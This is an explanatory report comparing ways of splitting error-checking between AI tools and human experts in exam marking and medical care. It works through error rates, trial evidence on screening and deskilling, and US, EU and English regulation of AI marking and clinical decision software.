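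Human examiners also differ in severity, but if a board hands out scripts at random, which students get a harsh examiner is a matter of chance. Software passes answers on to examiners based on how they are written, so a difference in severity between the two could affect the same kinds of students every year. A board can reduce this problem by dividing the exam by question, with software marking every student's short factual answers and examiners marking every student's reasoning. Williamson mentions a similar split by assessment objective, and warns that the software and the examiner might both give credit for the same point. A board could also have people re-mark every answer near the pass mark, whether software or an examiner marked it first.

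This kind of unfairness matters less in medicine. Whether a woman has breast cancer doesn't depend on who reads her mammogram, so she has little reason to object to a different kind of reader if it is no more likely to miss a cancer.

### People audit a sample

In an audit, the AI decides every case and people check a small share of them, preferably without seeing the AI's decisions. A 5% audit misses about 19 in 20 errors, so its purpose is to measure the error rate and find errors that repeat. If the software fails to recognise an abbreviation in 200 of 10,000 answers, a 5% audit will include about ten of them, and correcting the fault will fix all 200. If the fault affects only 20 answers, the audit has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95²⁰).

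Williamson asks what a board should do after finding a wrong mark. The board may have to re-mark every answer by hand, losing the saving, unless somebody can explain the error. Examiners could then re-mark only the affected answers, but this brings back the problem of different candidates having different markers. In a hospital, an audit finds the error after the patient has had the treatment, so auditing suits outputs that can do little harm.

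### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose 10,000 students each write a short answer worth one mark, and make these assumptions:

- The AI gives the wrong mark to 5% of the answers, or 500.
- An examiner working alone gives the wrong mark to 10%, or 1,000. These include 200 of the 500 that the AI gets wrong, because some answers are hard for both.
- An examiner who reviews the AI's marks catches 40% of its errors and overturns 1% of its correct marks.
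- A third marker settles 90% of disagreements correctly.

The catch rate of 40% is not especially pessimistic. Working alone, the examiner would give the right mark in 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong. If she stuck to her view in about two-thirds of those cases after seeing the AI's mark, as doctors did in the dermatology and lung pathology studies, she would catch 40% of the AI's errors.

| Arrangement | Human marks needed | Wrong marks remaining |
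|---|---|---|
| Examiners alone | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| AI alone | 0 | 500 |
| An examiner reviews every AI mark | 10,000 | 395 |
| An examiner and the AI mark separately, and a third marker settles disagreements | 11,100 | 310 |
| Examiners audit 5% of the AI's marks | 555 | about 490 |

With full review, examiners correct 200 of the AI's errors but change 95 of its correct marks to incorrect ones. With separate marking, the examiner and the AI disagree on 1,100 answers, and a third marker gets 110 of those wrong. The third marker never sees the 200 answers that both the examiner and the AI get wrong. In the audit, examiners mark 500 answers without seeing the AI's marks, and a third marker settles about 55 disagreements.

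Full review needs 90% as many human marks as separate marking and leaves about a quarter more errors. It would compare better if reviewing a mark took much less time than marking afresh, but a quick review would probably also catch fewer errors.

When the examiner and the AI mark separately, most of the errors that remain are ones they both made. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only 50 errors, and 190 wrong marks would remain instead of 310. A board should therefore find out how often its examiners and its software make the same mistakes, because it can't work this out from their separate accuracy rates.

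The figures for separate marking also apply when software checks the examiner, if every disagreement goes to a third marker. This arrangement removes more than two-thirds of the errors that examiners make alone, and adds 11% to the human marking. A second human marker for every answer would double the human marking.

A board could save most of that work by having examiners separately mark only the answers that the AI flags as doubtful. Suppose it flags 2,000 answers, and these contain 350 of its 500 errors. Examiners and third markers then give about 2,350 marks, and about 325 errors remain, nearly as few as with separate marking of everything. If the flags were no better than chance, about 460 errors would remain. The arrangement therefore depends entirely on how well the AI flags its errors, and it also treats candidates differently.

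### One reader or two

The best evidence for using AI to direct human attention comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

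About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Each woman's mammograms therefore had about 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, which matches the 44% fall in reading work the trial measured. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

Single reading might miss some dangerous cancers even if it finds more overall, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive and are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%,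 and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, was just within that limit. The difference could easily be chance, so the result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is less of an improvement than it seems, because it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have saved some women from a worse cancer later, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured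 neither deaths from breast cancer nor such overdiagnosis.

MASAI is still much stronger evidence than any study of AI marking. It compared whole screening arrangements, not just the accuracy of a model, and followed women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. A non-randomised study of 463,094 women in Germany also favoured AI, with radiologists finding 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

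A radiologist looked at every mammogram in MASAI, however low its risk score, so the trial doesn't support letting software handle routine cases alone. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images. An exam board copying this design could give every script one examiner and use software to choose which scripts get a second. But the board would have nothing like interval cancers to count, so it would have to rely on senior examiners re-marking a sample of the scripts that only one examiner had marked.

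### Treating AI like a trainee

Hospitals already have a way to decide how closely to supervise someone whose abilities they can't fully observe. A trainee starts by observing, then works with a supervisor in the room, then with one nearby, and finally alone. Supervisors make these entrustment decisions one task at a time, because a trainee who can take a history may not be ready to insert a chest drain.

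Gin and colleagues propose the same procedure for AI in the training of health professionals. A school first chooses a specific task, such as screening applications or judging the quality of supervisors' feedback. It then assesses the tool's ability, integrity and benevolence for that task, and uses an entrustment scale designed for AI to decide how much supervision the tool needs. The school can increase or reduce supervision as evidence comes in. For example, a teacher might spend a term reading every comment that a model writes on practice answers, then check one in twenty, and go back to reading all of them after the model is updated.

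Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, build on this proposal and set out six levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No entrustment | Nothing. This level covers unreviewed decisions about admission, grades, professionalism and progression | Not permitted |
| 1. Clerical assistant | Formats, summarises, translates and drafts low-stakes material | A person reviews it |
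| 2. Learning aid | Explains topics, sets quizzes and gives practice feedback | Students learn to verify it and record important help |
| 3. Simulator or coach | Plays patients and asks questions after a simulation | Teachers define the scenario and review outputs |
| 4. Co-designer | Helps to write cases, mark schemes and exam questions | Experts validate the results, check for bias and track versions |
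| 5. Decision support | Identifies students who may need help, or summarises evidence for a progress committee | Local testing, audit records, a responsible person and a right of appeal |

Patil and colleagues order their levels by the harm an unreviewed error could do, so the conditions get stricter towards the top. A trainee, by contrast, reaches a higher level by doing well, and her supervisor then steps back. Explaining kidney disease perfectly does not qualify a model to advise a progress committee. The scale is useful for sorting proposed uses by risk, but a school can't use it to decide when to stop checking every output.

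*SCALES-AI*, a framework for teaching emergency medicine, is closer to the original idea. Its levels run from "not appropriate" to full autonomy for low-stakes tasks, and each specifies how much supervision is needed and how often to audit. A change to the model, its instructions, its source documents or the relevant clinical guideline triggers a new assessment.

Such triggers are necessary because software doesn't develop as a trainee does. Patil and colleagues point out that an AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction and may get worse without warning when its maker updates it. A teacher who corrects a misleading comment may see it again the next day unless somebody changes the product. Even an update that improves the software can change how checking is divided. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the software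 version used in MASAI with a newer one. The old version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the new version to 93.5%. In a clinic that followed MASAI's rule, the update would change which women get two readers.

Supervisors also know how trainees usually fail. A student who can manage a rare immune disease can almost certainly tell which patient she is writing about, so nobody checks. Language models, however, have given good advice about the wrong patient and marked the wrong piece of text. A model's success on hard tasks is therefore weaker evidence that it can do easy ones than a trainee's success would be, and a supervisor has to test a model on things that can be taken for granted in a person.

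Finally, a trainee knows she is accountable for her work, which gives her a reason to ask for help when she is unsure. Supervisors rely on this when they leave her to work alone. Software can't be held responsible, so someone else has to accept responsibility each time a school gives it more independence. The comparison with trainees is still useful, mainly because it encourages schools to trust a tool with one task at a time, based on evidence from that task.

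### Do overseers stay able to check?

Every arrangement with a human check depends on people staying good at the task after years of working with AI. In the example with 10,000 answers, suppose the examiners' skills decline and they catch 20% of the AI's errors instead of 40%. Full review would then leave 495 wrong marks, and the board would be paying for 10,000 reviews to reduce the total by five.

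The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used AI. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before and after the change. The 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

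The patients may have differed between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that can't explain the fall because it should have raised the detection rate slightly. But The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% in the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

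A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
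|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after using AI than before, but the data are compatible with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a moderate loss of skill is possible.

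The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. This would be reassuring about doctors' underlying skill, but less so about oversight, because an overseer works with the AI every day. The Norwegian trial also excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, so it would not have shown a decline in finding those.

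Other evidence is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, but doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons, which could have offset a loss of skill. *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors using AI became more accurate each month at identifying types of growth. The researchers took this as a sign that AI may teach doctors. But accuracy without AI, which should rise if doctors are gaining skill, didn't rise significantly, so they may have learned only to use the tool.

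Skills can fade over longer periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had relied on automated software (not AI) for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, told the magazine that there is no established remedy.

Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of AI marking. This is still a prediction, but a reasonable one. Examiners learn the standard by reading hundreds of ordinary answers, and boards choose their senior examiners from people who have done so for years. If software marks the ordinary answers, new examiners will see only the unusual ones, and in time few people may be left who can judge whether the software's marks are right.

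Examiners who mark separately from the AI keep practising, and the board can see from the disagreements whether their marking is getting worse. Examiners who review the AI's marks get less practice at forming their own judgements. A 5% audit can keep only a few people in practice, because 500 answers shared among 50 examiners is ten each. A board that relies on audits might do better to give all 500 to a small group and accept that the others will lose their skills.

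### Trainees who never acquire the skill

An experienced doctor who relies on AI may lose a skill, but a trainee who does so may never acquire it. Patil and colleagues give the example of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Students learn to reason by turning a patient's story into an assessment and a plan, and a student who never writes the notes may never practise this.

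Scientific American reports a randomised trial by researchers at Anthropic that tested a similar worry in programmers. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code, which is what an overseer has to do. The trial covered only one short task, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of training.

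*AI In Dental Education* therefore recommends that students show they can do a task without AI before being trusted to do it with AI, and that schools keep testing some of their reasoning without AI afterwards. Many trainees seem to want something similar. In a US survey for *Training future endoscopists*, nearly 82% of trainee gastroenterologists agreed that every programme should offer experience with AI detection, but most thought it should start in the second year or later.

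This advice has a drawback, because AI helps trainees most. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI detection to trainees and other early-career doctors first, and withholding it for a year would probably lead trainees to miss some patients' growths. A supervisor who watches the screen can prevent some of that harm. The Norwegian results don't show when to introduce AI, since even the least experienced doctors in the trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies without it.

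## What do regulators require of the tool, and what do they leave to the professional?

Hospitals and exam boards can't choose freely among these ways of dividing the checking, because regulators forbid some and make others easier. The US rule for clinical software depends on whether a doctor could check a recommendation. The European Union (EU) will require makers to design for human oversight, but has postponed most of those duties. England's exams regulator requires a human marker. None of these regulators sets a minimum share of errors that the human checker must catch.

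### Four conditions in US law

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device. Before selling a device, the maker often has to submit evidence about it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for premarket review. In 2016, however, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets this exclusion. The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier.

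To escape regulation as a device, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, such as symptoms and test results, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
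4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

An antibiotic tool for the man with pneumonia could read his symptoms, allergy record, kidney result and the radiologist's report on his chest X-ray, but it would be a device if it analysed the X-ray itself. The number of measurements also matters, because one blood glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.

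These distinctions don't depend on how serious an error could be. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient can avoid device status, but software that counts white blood cells on a digital slide can't. This makes some sense if the aim is to let doctors retrace the software's work, because a doctor can read the studies behind a drug ranking but would have to recount the cells to check a cell count.

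### What the maker should disclose

The FDA advises makers to state who should use the software and for which patients, and to list the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can tell whether the software was tested on patients like hers. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing ones. The antibiotic tool should warn the doctor if it found no kidney result.

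The FDA's guidance isn't binding, so makers may use other approaches. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary on the first January version of the guidance, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) think the FDA now expects less detail than it did in 2022. The agency accepts a summary of the general approach and warns against overloading doctors with information. This is sensible because busy doctors won't read long explanations of an algorithm, but it also suits companies that want to keep their methods secret.

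One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it still counts as a device because the doctor can't tell what information it used, whether the maker kept the training and test data separate, or which facts most influenced the recommendation. By the same reasoning, a tool with much weaker evidence could perhaps avoid premarket review if its maker described that evidence openly.

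### Urgent decisions and advice to patients

The FDA still regulates software that raises an alarm for sepsis or a stroke as a device, reasoning that a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. It also still regulates software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but is more lenient about predictions of future risk in general. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that it is not clear how far in the future a predicted event must be for the software to qualify for this leniency.

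Pneumonia shows why it is difficult to use urgency to decide which software counts as a medical device. The FDA's examples of software that can avoid device status include software that lists treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms. But if a patient's blood pressure is falling dangerously, the doctor may have only minutes to choose. The software's legal status depends on the use its maker intends, so it doesn't change when a particular patient gets worse.

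The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. If the antibiotic tool gave its recommendation directly to the man with pneumonia, it would be a device no matter how well it explained the recommendation. But the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software that patients use.

Whether device law covers a product also depends on the product's intended use. A general chatbot may not be covered if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even if many doctors use it that way.

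### One recommendation instead of a list

In 2022, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

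Lawyers disagree about what this means. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, says such software can qualify for the exclusion. Gonzalez and Newberger think the software still fails the condition about recommendations, but that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The wording of the guidance supports Gonzalez and Newberger. Makers can sell the software either way, but the FDA could start regulating it without any change in the law.

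The new policy is also hard to apply because the maker has to design one product for all patients, and the number of appropriate options varies between them. For the man with pneumonia, doxycycline and levofloxacin might both be reasonable, but a tool that names only levofloxacin doesn't show the doctor that she has a choice. A list isn't always safer, though, since radiologists in one experiment often followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list of five.

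### The checking passes to the clinician

A maker that believes its software meets the four conditions doesn't have to submit it to the FDA, so nobody outside the company has to examine its error rate before doctors use it. For this software, the maker and the hospital are also exempt from the duty to report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices. The law relies on the doctor to catch errors when reviewing each recommendation.

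The FDA warns in its guidance that automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice, or to miss something because no prompt appeared. It uses this warning mainly to justify regulating urgent and highly automated tools, but the physicians in the trials with planted errors weren't treating emergencies, and the errors still lowered their scores considerably.

Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. This is a fair criticism of the guidance but not of the concern itself, for which recent medical experiments would have given the FDA much better evidence. Those experiments also suggest that doctors can over-rely on a recommendation even when they have enough time to review it.

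The exemption requires software to let doctors review its recommendations, whether or not they actually do so. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it doesn't ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations doctors catch. Developers could measure this by planting errors in prepared cases, which would cost much less than a trial with patients and would test the assumption behind the exemption.

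There is a good case for exempting some software, such as drug-allergy alerts. They are simple and useful, and reviewing each one before sale would delay them for little benefit. Textbooks don't need the FDA's permission either, although they don't recommend a drug for a particular patient. Congress also let the health secretary regulate a type of software again if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the secretary would need evidence of that danger, which is harder to collect when nobody has to report injuries.

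### Why the EU treats both fields as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its strictest requirements on others, which it classes as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess the product. Most medical AI, including clinical decision support, meets this test.

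The EU AI Act classifies educational AI as high-risk when it is intended for particular listed uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) deal separately with systems that determine admission and systems that evaluate learning outcomes. A model that marks a final exam is therefore high-risk. A model that marks practice answers to decide what a student should study next also seems to be high-risk, because the Act's wording includes evaluations that steer learning. The Act is stricter here than a classification based on how much harm a wrong mark could do.

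Some tools on the education list can fall outside the high-risk category, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble also mentions software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. Software that checks for mistakes after a person has marked the work can therefore face lighter rules than software that marks first. The e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act* adds that administrative support and drafting may raise different questions from decisions about learners.

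The exception for procedural tasks could exempt tools that still do harm. The preamble's examples include software that turns unstructured data into structured data, which is close to what Thalamus Cortex did when it copied grades from transcripts. A similar tool in Europe might claim the exception, although a wrong failing grade could keep an applicant from getting an interview. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces two limits on the exception. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and calculating a percentile for each applicant might well count as profiling. A maker that claims the exception also has to document its reasons and register.

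### Designing a tool that people can oversee

Makers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to the text in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act Human oversight*. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the overseer should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or override an output, and interrupt the system. Other articles of the Act cover matters such as risk management, data, record keeping and accuracy.

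For the antibiotic tool, this could mean showing the allergy and kidney results beside the recommendation and making the reject button as easy to reach as the accept button. The requirement about automation bias is the weakest, because a doctor can know about the bias and still be swayed by it. The physicians in the first trial with planted errors had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

The Act calls the organisation that uses a system its deployer. Under Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a deployer such as a hospital or medical school must follow the maker's instructions and assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a junior examiner who needs a senior colleague's permission to change the AI's mark may not bother. Support could include enough time, but the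 Act doesn't specify how many outputs one person may review in an hour.

A school can also take on the maker's duties. If it sets up a general chatbot to mark final exams, the Act treats the school as the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the purpose of a product that wasn't high-risk. Few medical schools could easily produce the technical documentation required of a provider.

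The Act doesn't generally require a person to check each output. It does generally require two people to confirm a match before anybody acts on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, but it doesn't extend this rule to medicine or education. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker has to state in the tool's instructions, but it sets no maximum error rate.

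### What applies in December 2026

The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explaining that technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance weren't ready. The deployers' duties are in the same part of the Act, so the postponement covers them too.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI, and a duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI |
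| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the listed uses, including admission and marking |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

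The duties already in force affect hospitals and schools only in limited ways. One ban covers AI that infers people's emotions in education or at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore can't use software that judges from a student's face whether she was anxious during a simulated consultation. The July regulation also relaxed the duty on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff knew enough, but now only have to take measures to help them learn. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties were not postponed.

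Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a company starts selling a tool before the relevant deadline, the high-risk requirements apply only once the tool's design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. If the maker replaces a tool's language model every few months, the tool might lose this exemption quickly. But the maker could argue that putting a new model behind the same interface isn't a significant change in design, even if the new model gives different advice.

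The delay leaves a larger gap in education than in medicine. Medical software already has to comply with EU device law, which usually requires an independent assessment. No equivalent law covers marking software, although data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people and, in many cases, gives them a right to human intervention.

The rules for medicine could change again before 2028. Companies asked for medical devices to be regulated only under device law, and the European Parliament supported this, but the final regulation made that change for machinery and not for medical devices. Osborne Clarke describes a separate Commission proposal that would make the same change for medical devices, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

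### Why AI can't be the sole marker in England

Ofqual wrote to all exam boards in September 2023 to confirm that its rules don't allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) later explained that this is because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and because AI could make marking unfair through bias, inaccuracy or marks that nobody can explain. In slides for exams officers in January 2026, Ofqual (2026) clarified that the ban applies to every component of a qualification, including coursework.

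The requirement for human judgement is based on the definition of an assessor in Ofqual's *Section J*, which is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using criteria to judge what a student has achieved. The awarding body Gateway Qualifications concluded that AI can't meet this definition (*AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, 2023). It banned AI as the sole marker both in its own marking and for work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

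The definition is not decisive, because Section J also provides that "person" includes companies unless the context suggests otherwise. An exam board might therefore argue that the board is the assessor and the software is its tool. The reference to making judgements probably defeats this argument, and Ofqual has made its own interpretation clear, but "human being" would be better wording for a lasting ban.

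Better technology could answer only some of Ofqual's objections. If a model were accurate, fair and easy to explain, the risk of unfairness would be much smaller, but the model still wouldn't be a person, so Ofqual would also have to change its definition. Ofqual has said it may amend its rules on AI, and that it needs more evidence before it could accept AI as a sole marker, so it doesn't seem to regard the definition as a permanent barrier. For now, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", but promising for quality assurance and training markers.

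The ban also doesn't specify how much a human marker has to do. If an examiner approves one of the AI's marks every ten seconds, the AI isn't formally the sole marker, but the examiner is hardly using criteria to judge the student's work. Ofqual could address this by requiring examiners to record their own mark before they see the AI's.

Software can still mark some tests alone, such as multiple-choice ones, because Ofqual doesn't count a system as AI if human experts set out exactly which answers earn marks and the system can't go beyond them. Ofqual's rules also don't cover university degrees, so they wouldn't stop a medical school from using a model to mark the page on chest pain.

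### Texas lets software mark most written answers

Texas allows a use of automated scoring that Ofqual forbids. In December 2023, the Texas Education Agency began using automated scoring for written answers in STAAR, the state's school tests. The stakes can be high because high school students normally have to pass five of these tests to graduate, including two English tests with essays.

The agency had people score about 3,000 sample answers twice, then used the results to develop the scoring software. The software scores every student's answer first, and people then rescore about a quarter of them. These include answers the software scores with low confidence, answers it doesn't recognise (such as those with a lot of slang or words from another language), and a random sample. This combines routing and auditing, both described earlier, and the software is the sole marker for most answers.

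Texas relies on evidence that the software agrees with human scorers, while Ofqual relies on having a person involved in every mark. The Texas system probably uses human time better, if the confidence ratings are good. But routing responses by confidence raises a common fairness problem, because students who use another language or unusual phrasing are more likely to get a human scorer. Ofqual's requirement to apply the same criteria to everyone would make this hard to defend in England, even without the ban.

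### Guidance for medical schools and hospitals

Medical schools in the United States have principles from the AAMC but few specific rules. Its 2025 principles for AI in medical education ask schools to:

- keep people at the centre
- use AI ethically and openly
- give learners equal access to it
- train teachers and learners
- develop courses with other disciplines
- protect data
- monitor and evaluate the tools

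These are reasonable aims, but a school could endorse all seven without knowing whether a model may mark a final exam.

The AAMC's separate principles for selecting students and residents are more useful. Under these principles, schools and programmes should understand what a tool predicts, guard against bias, notify applicants and explain its use, protect data, include human judgement, and keep evaluating the results. Notifying applicants and explaining the tool's use might have helped them catch the wrong grades in Cortex.

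US hospitals have somewhat more practical guidance. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to set up formal governance, train staff, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risk and bias, and monitor tools after adopting them. It also encourages hospitals to report AI safety incidents confidentially, which could replace some of the information lost when a tool doesn't count as a medical device.

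If a tool avoids premarket review, a hospital may be the first organisation other than the maker to test it. A large teaching hospital can run the tool on its own patients' records and compare the results for different groups, but a rural clinic with four doctors probably can't. A doctor who signs up for a free phone app may be using a tool that no hospital has tested. Hospitals could share their test results, though each would still need to do some local checking.

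### Decisions that no professional checks

Regulators have authorised a few tools to work without a professional checking each output. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, without a doctor having to interpret the images.

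The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients at ten clinics. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who didn't. It missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease. Missing allergies at that rate would be unacceptable in an antibiotic tool, but the misses are easier to accept here because many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined, and a missed patient should have another test within a year. A specialist also examines the patients whom the software refers, so a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary visit.

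The FDA required a clinical study for IDx-DR, which works alone, but requires no evidence for software whose recommendations it assumes doctors will check. This division would make sense if doctors caught nearly all the errors. If they catch only a minority, patients may be less protected from errors by some of the exempt tools than from errors by IDx-DR.

Utah has gone further by letting AI make treatment decisions. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The software asks the patient about symptoms and medical history, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for such experiments.

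The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections. A doctor has already chosen the drug, so the software's task is much easier than choosing an antibiotic. It still has to detect changes in the patient's health, because a blood pressure drug that was safe last year may be dangerous if the patient is now pregnant or her kidneys have failed.

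Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could work alone in that class. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a severe error would show only that the rate of severe errors was below about 1 in 83. If doctors reviewed 250 in each of 12 classes, 3,000 renewals without a severe error would lower that limit to about 1 in 1,000. But the lower limit would apply only to the average across classes, and the rate in one class could be much higher.

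Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is encouraging, but treating a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription is no longer safe. Agreement with doctors also doesn't show that either was right. Following patients after renewal and comparing them with similar patients who renewed through a clinic would provide better evidence. The comparison should include patients who ran out of medicine while waiting for an appointment, since preventing this is the best reason for the pilot.

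Utah can relax only its own rules, so a state waiver doesn't settle whether a tool that renews patients' prescriptions needs federal authorisation. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device.

### What each party has to check

The table compares the main regimes. The EU rows describe duties that don't yet apply, and the hospital guidance is voluntary.

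| Regime | Maker | Institution | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| US software that avoids device status | Whether the software meets the four conditions | Nothing under the FDA's rule; hospital guidance advises testing and monitoring | The basis for each recommendation |
| US medical device | Safety and effectiveness, often with FDA review before sale | Whether a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, which it must report | Depends on the authorised use; for IDx-DR, nobody interprets each image |
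| EU medical AI, from August 2028 | Risks, data, accuracy and whether people can oversee the system, as well as the requirements of device law | That staff follow the instructions and overseers are competent | Outputs, as the oversight arrangements require |
| EU marking and admission, from December 2027 | Risks, data, accuracy and whether people can oversee the system | That staff follow the instructions and overseers are competent | Outputs, as the oversight arrangements require |
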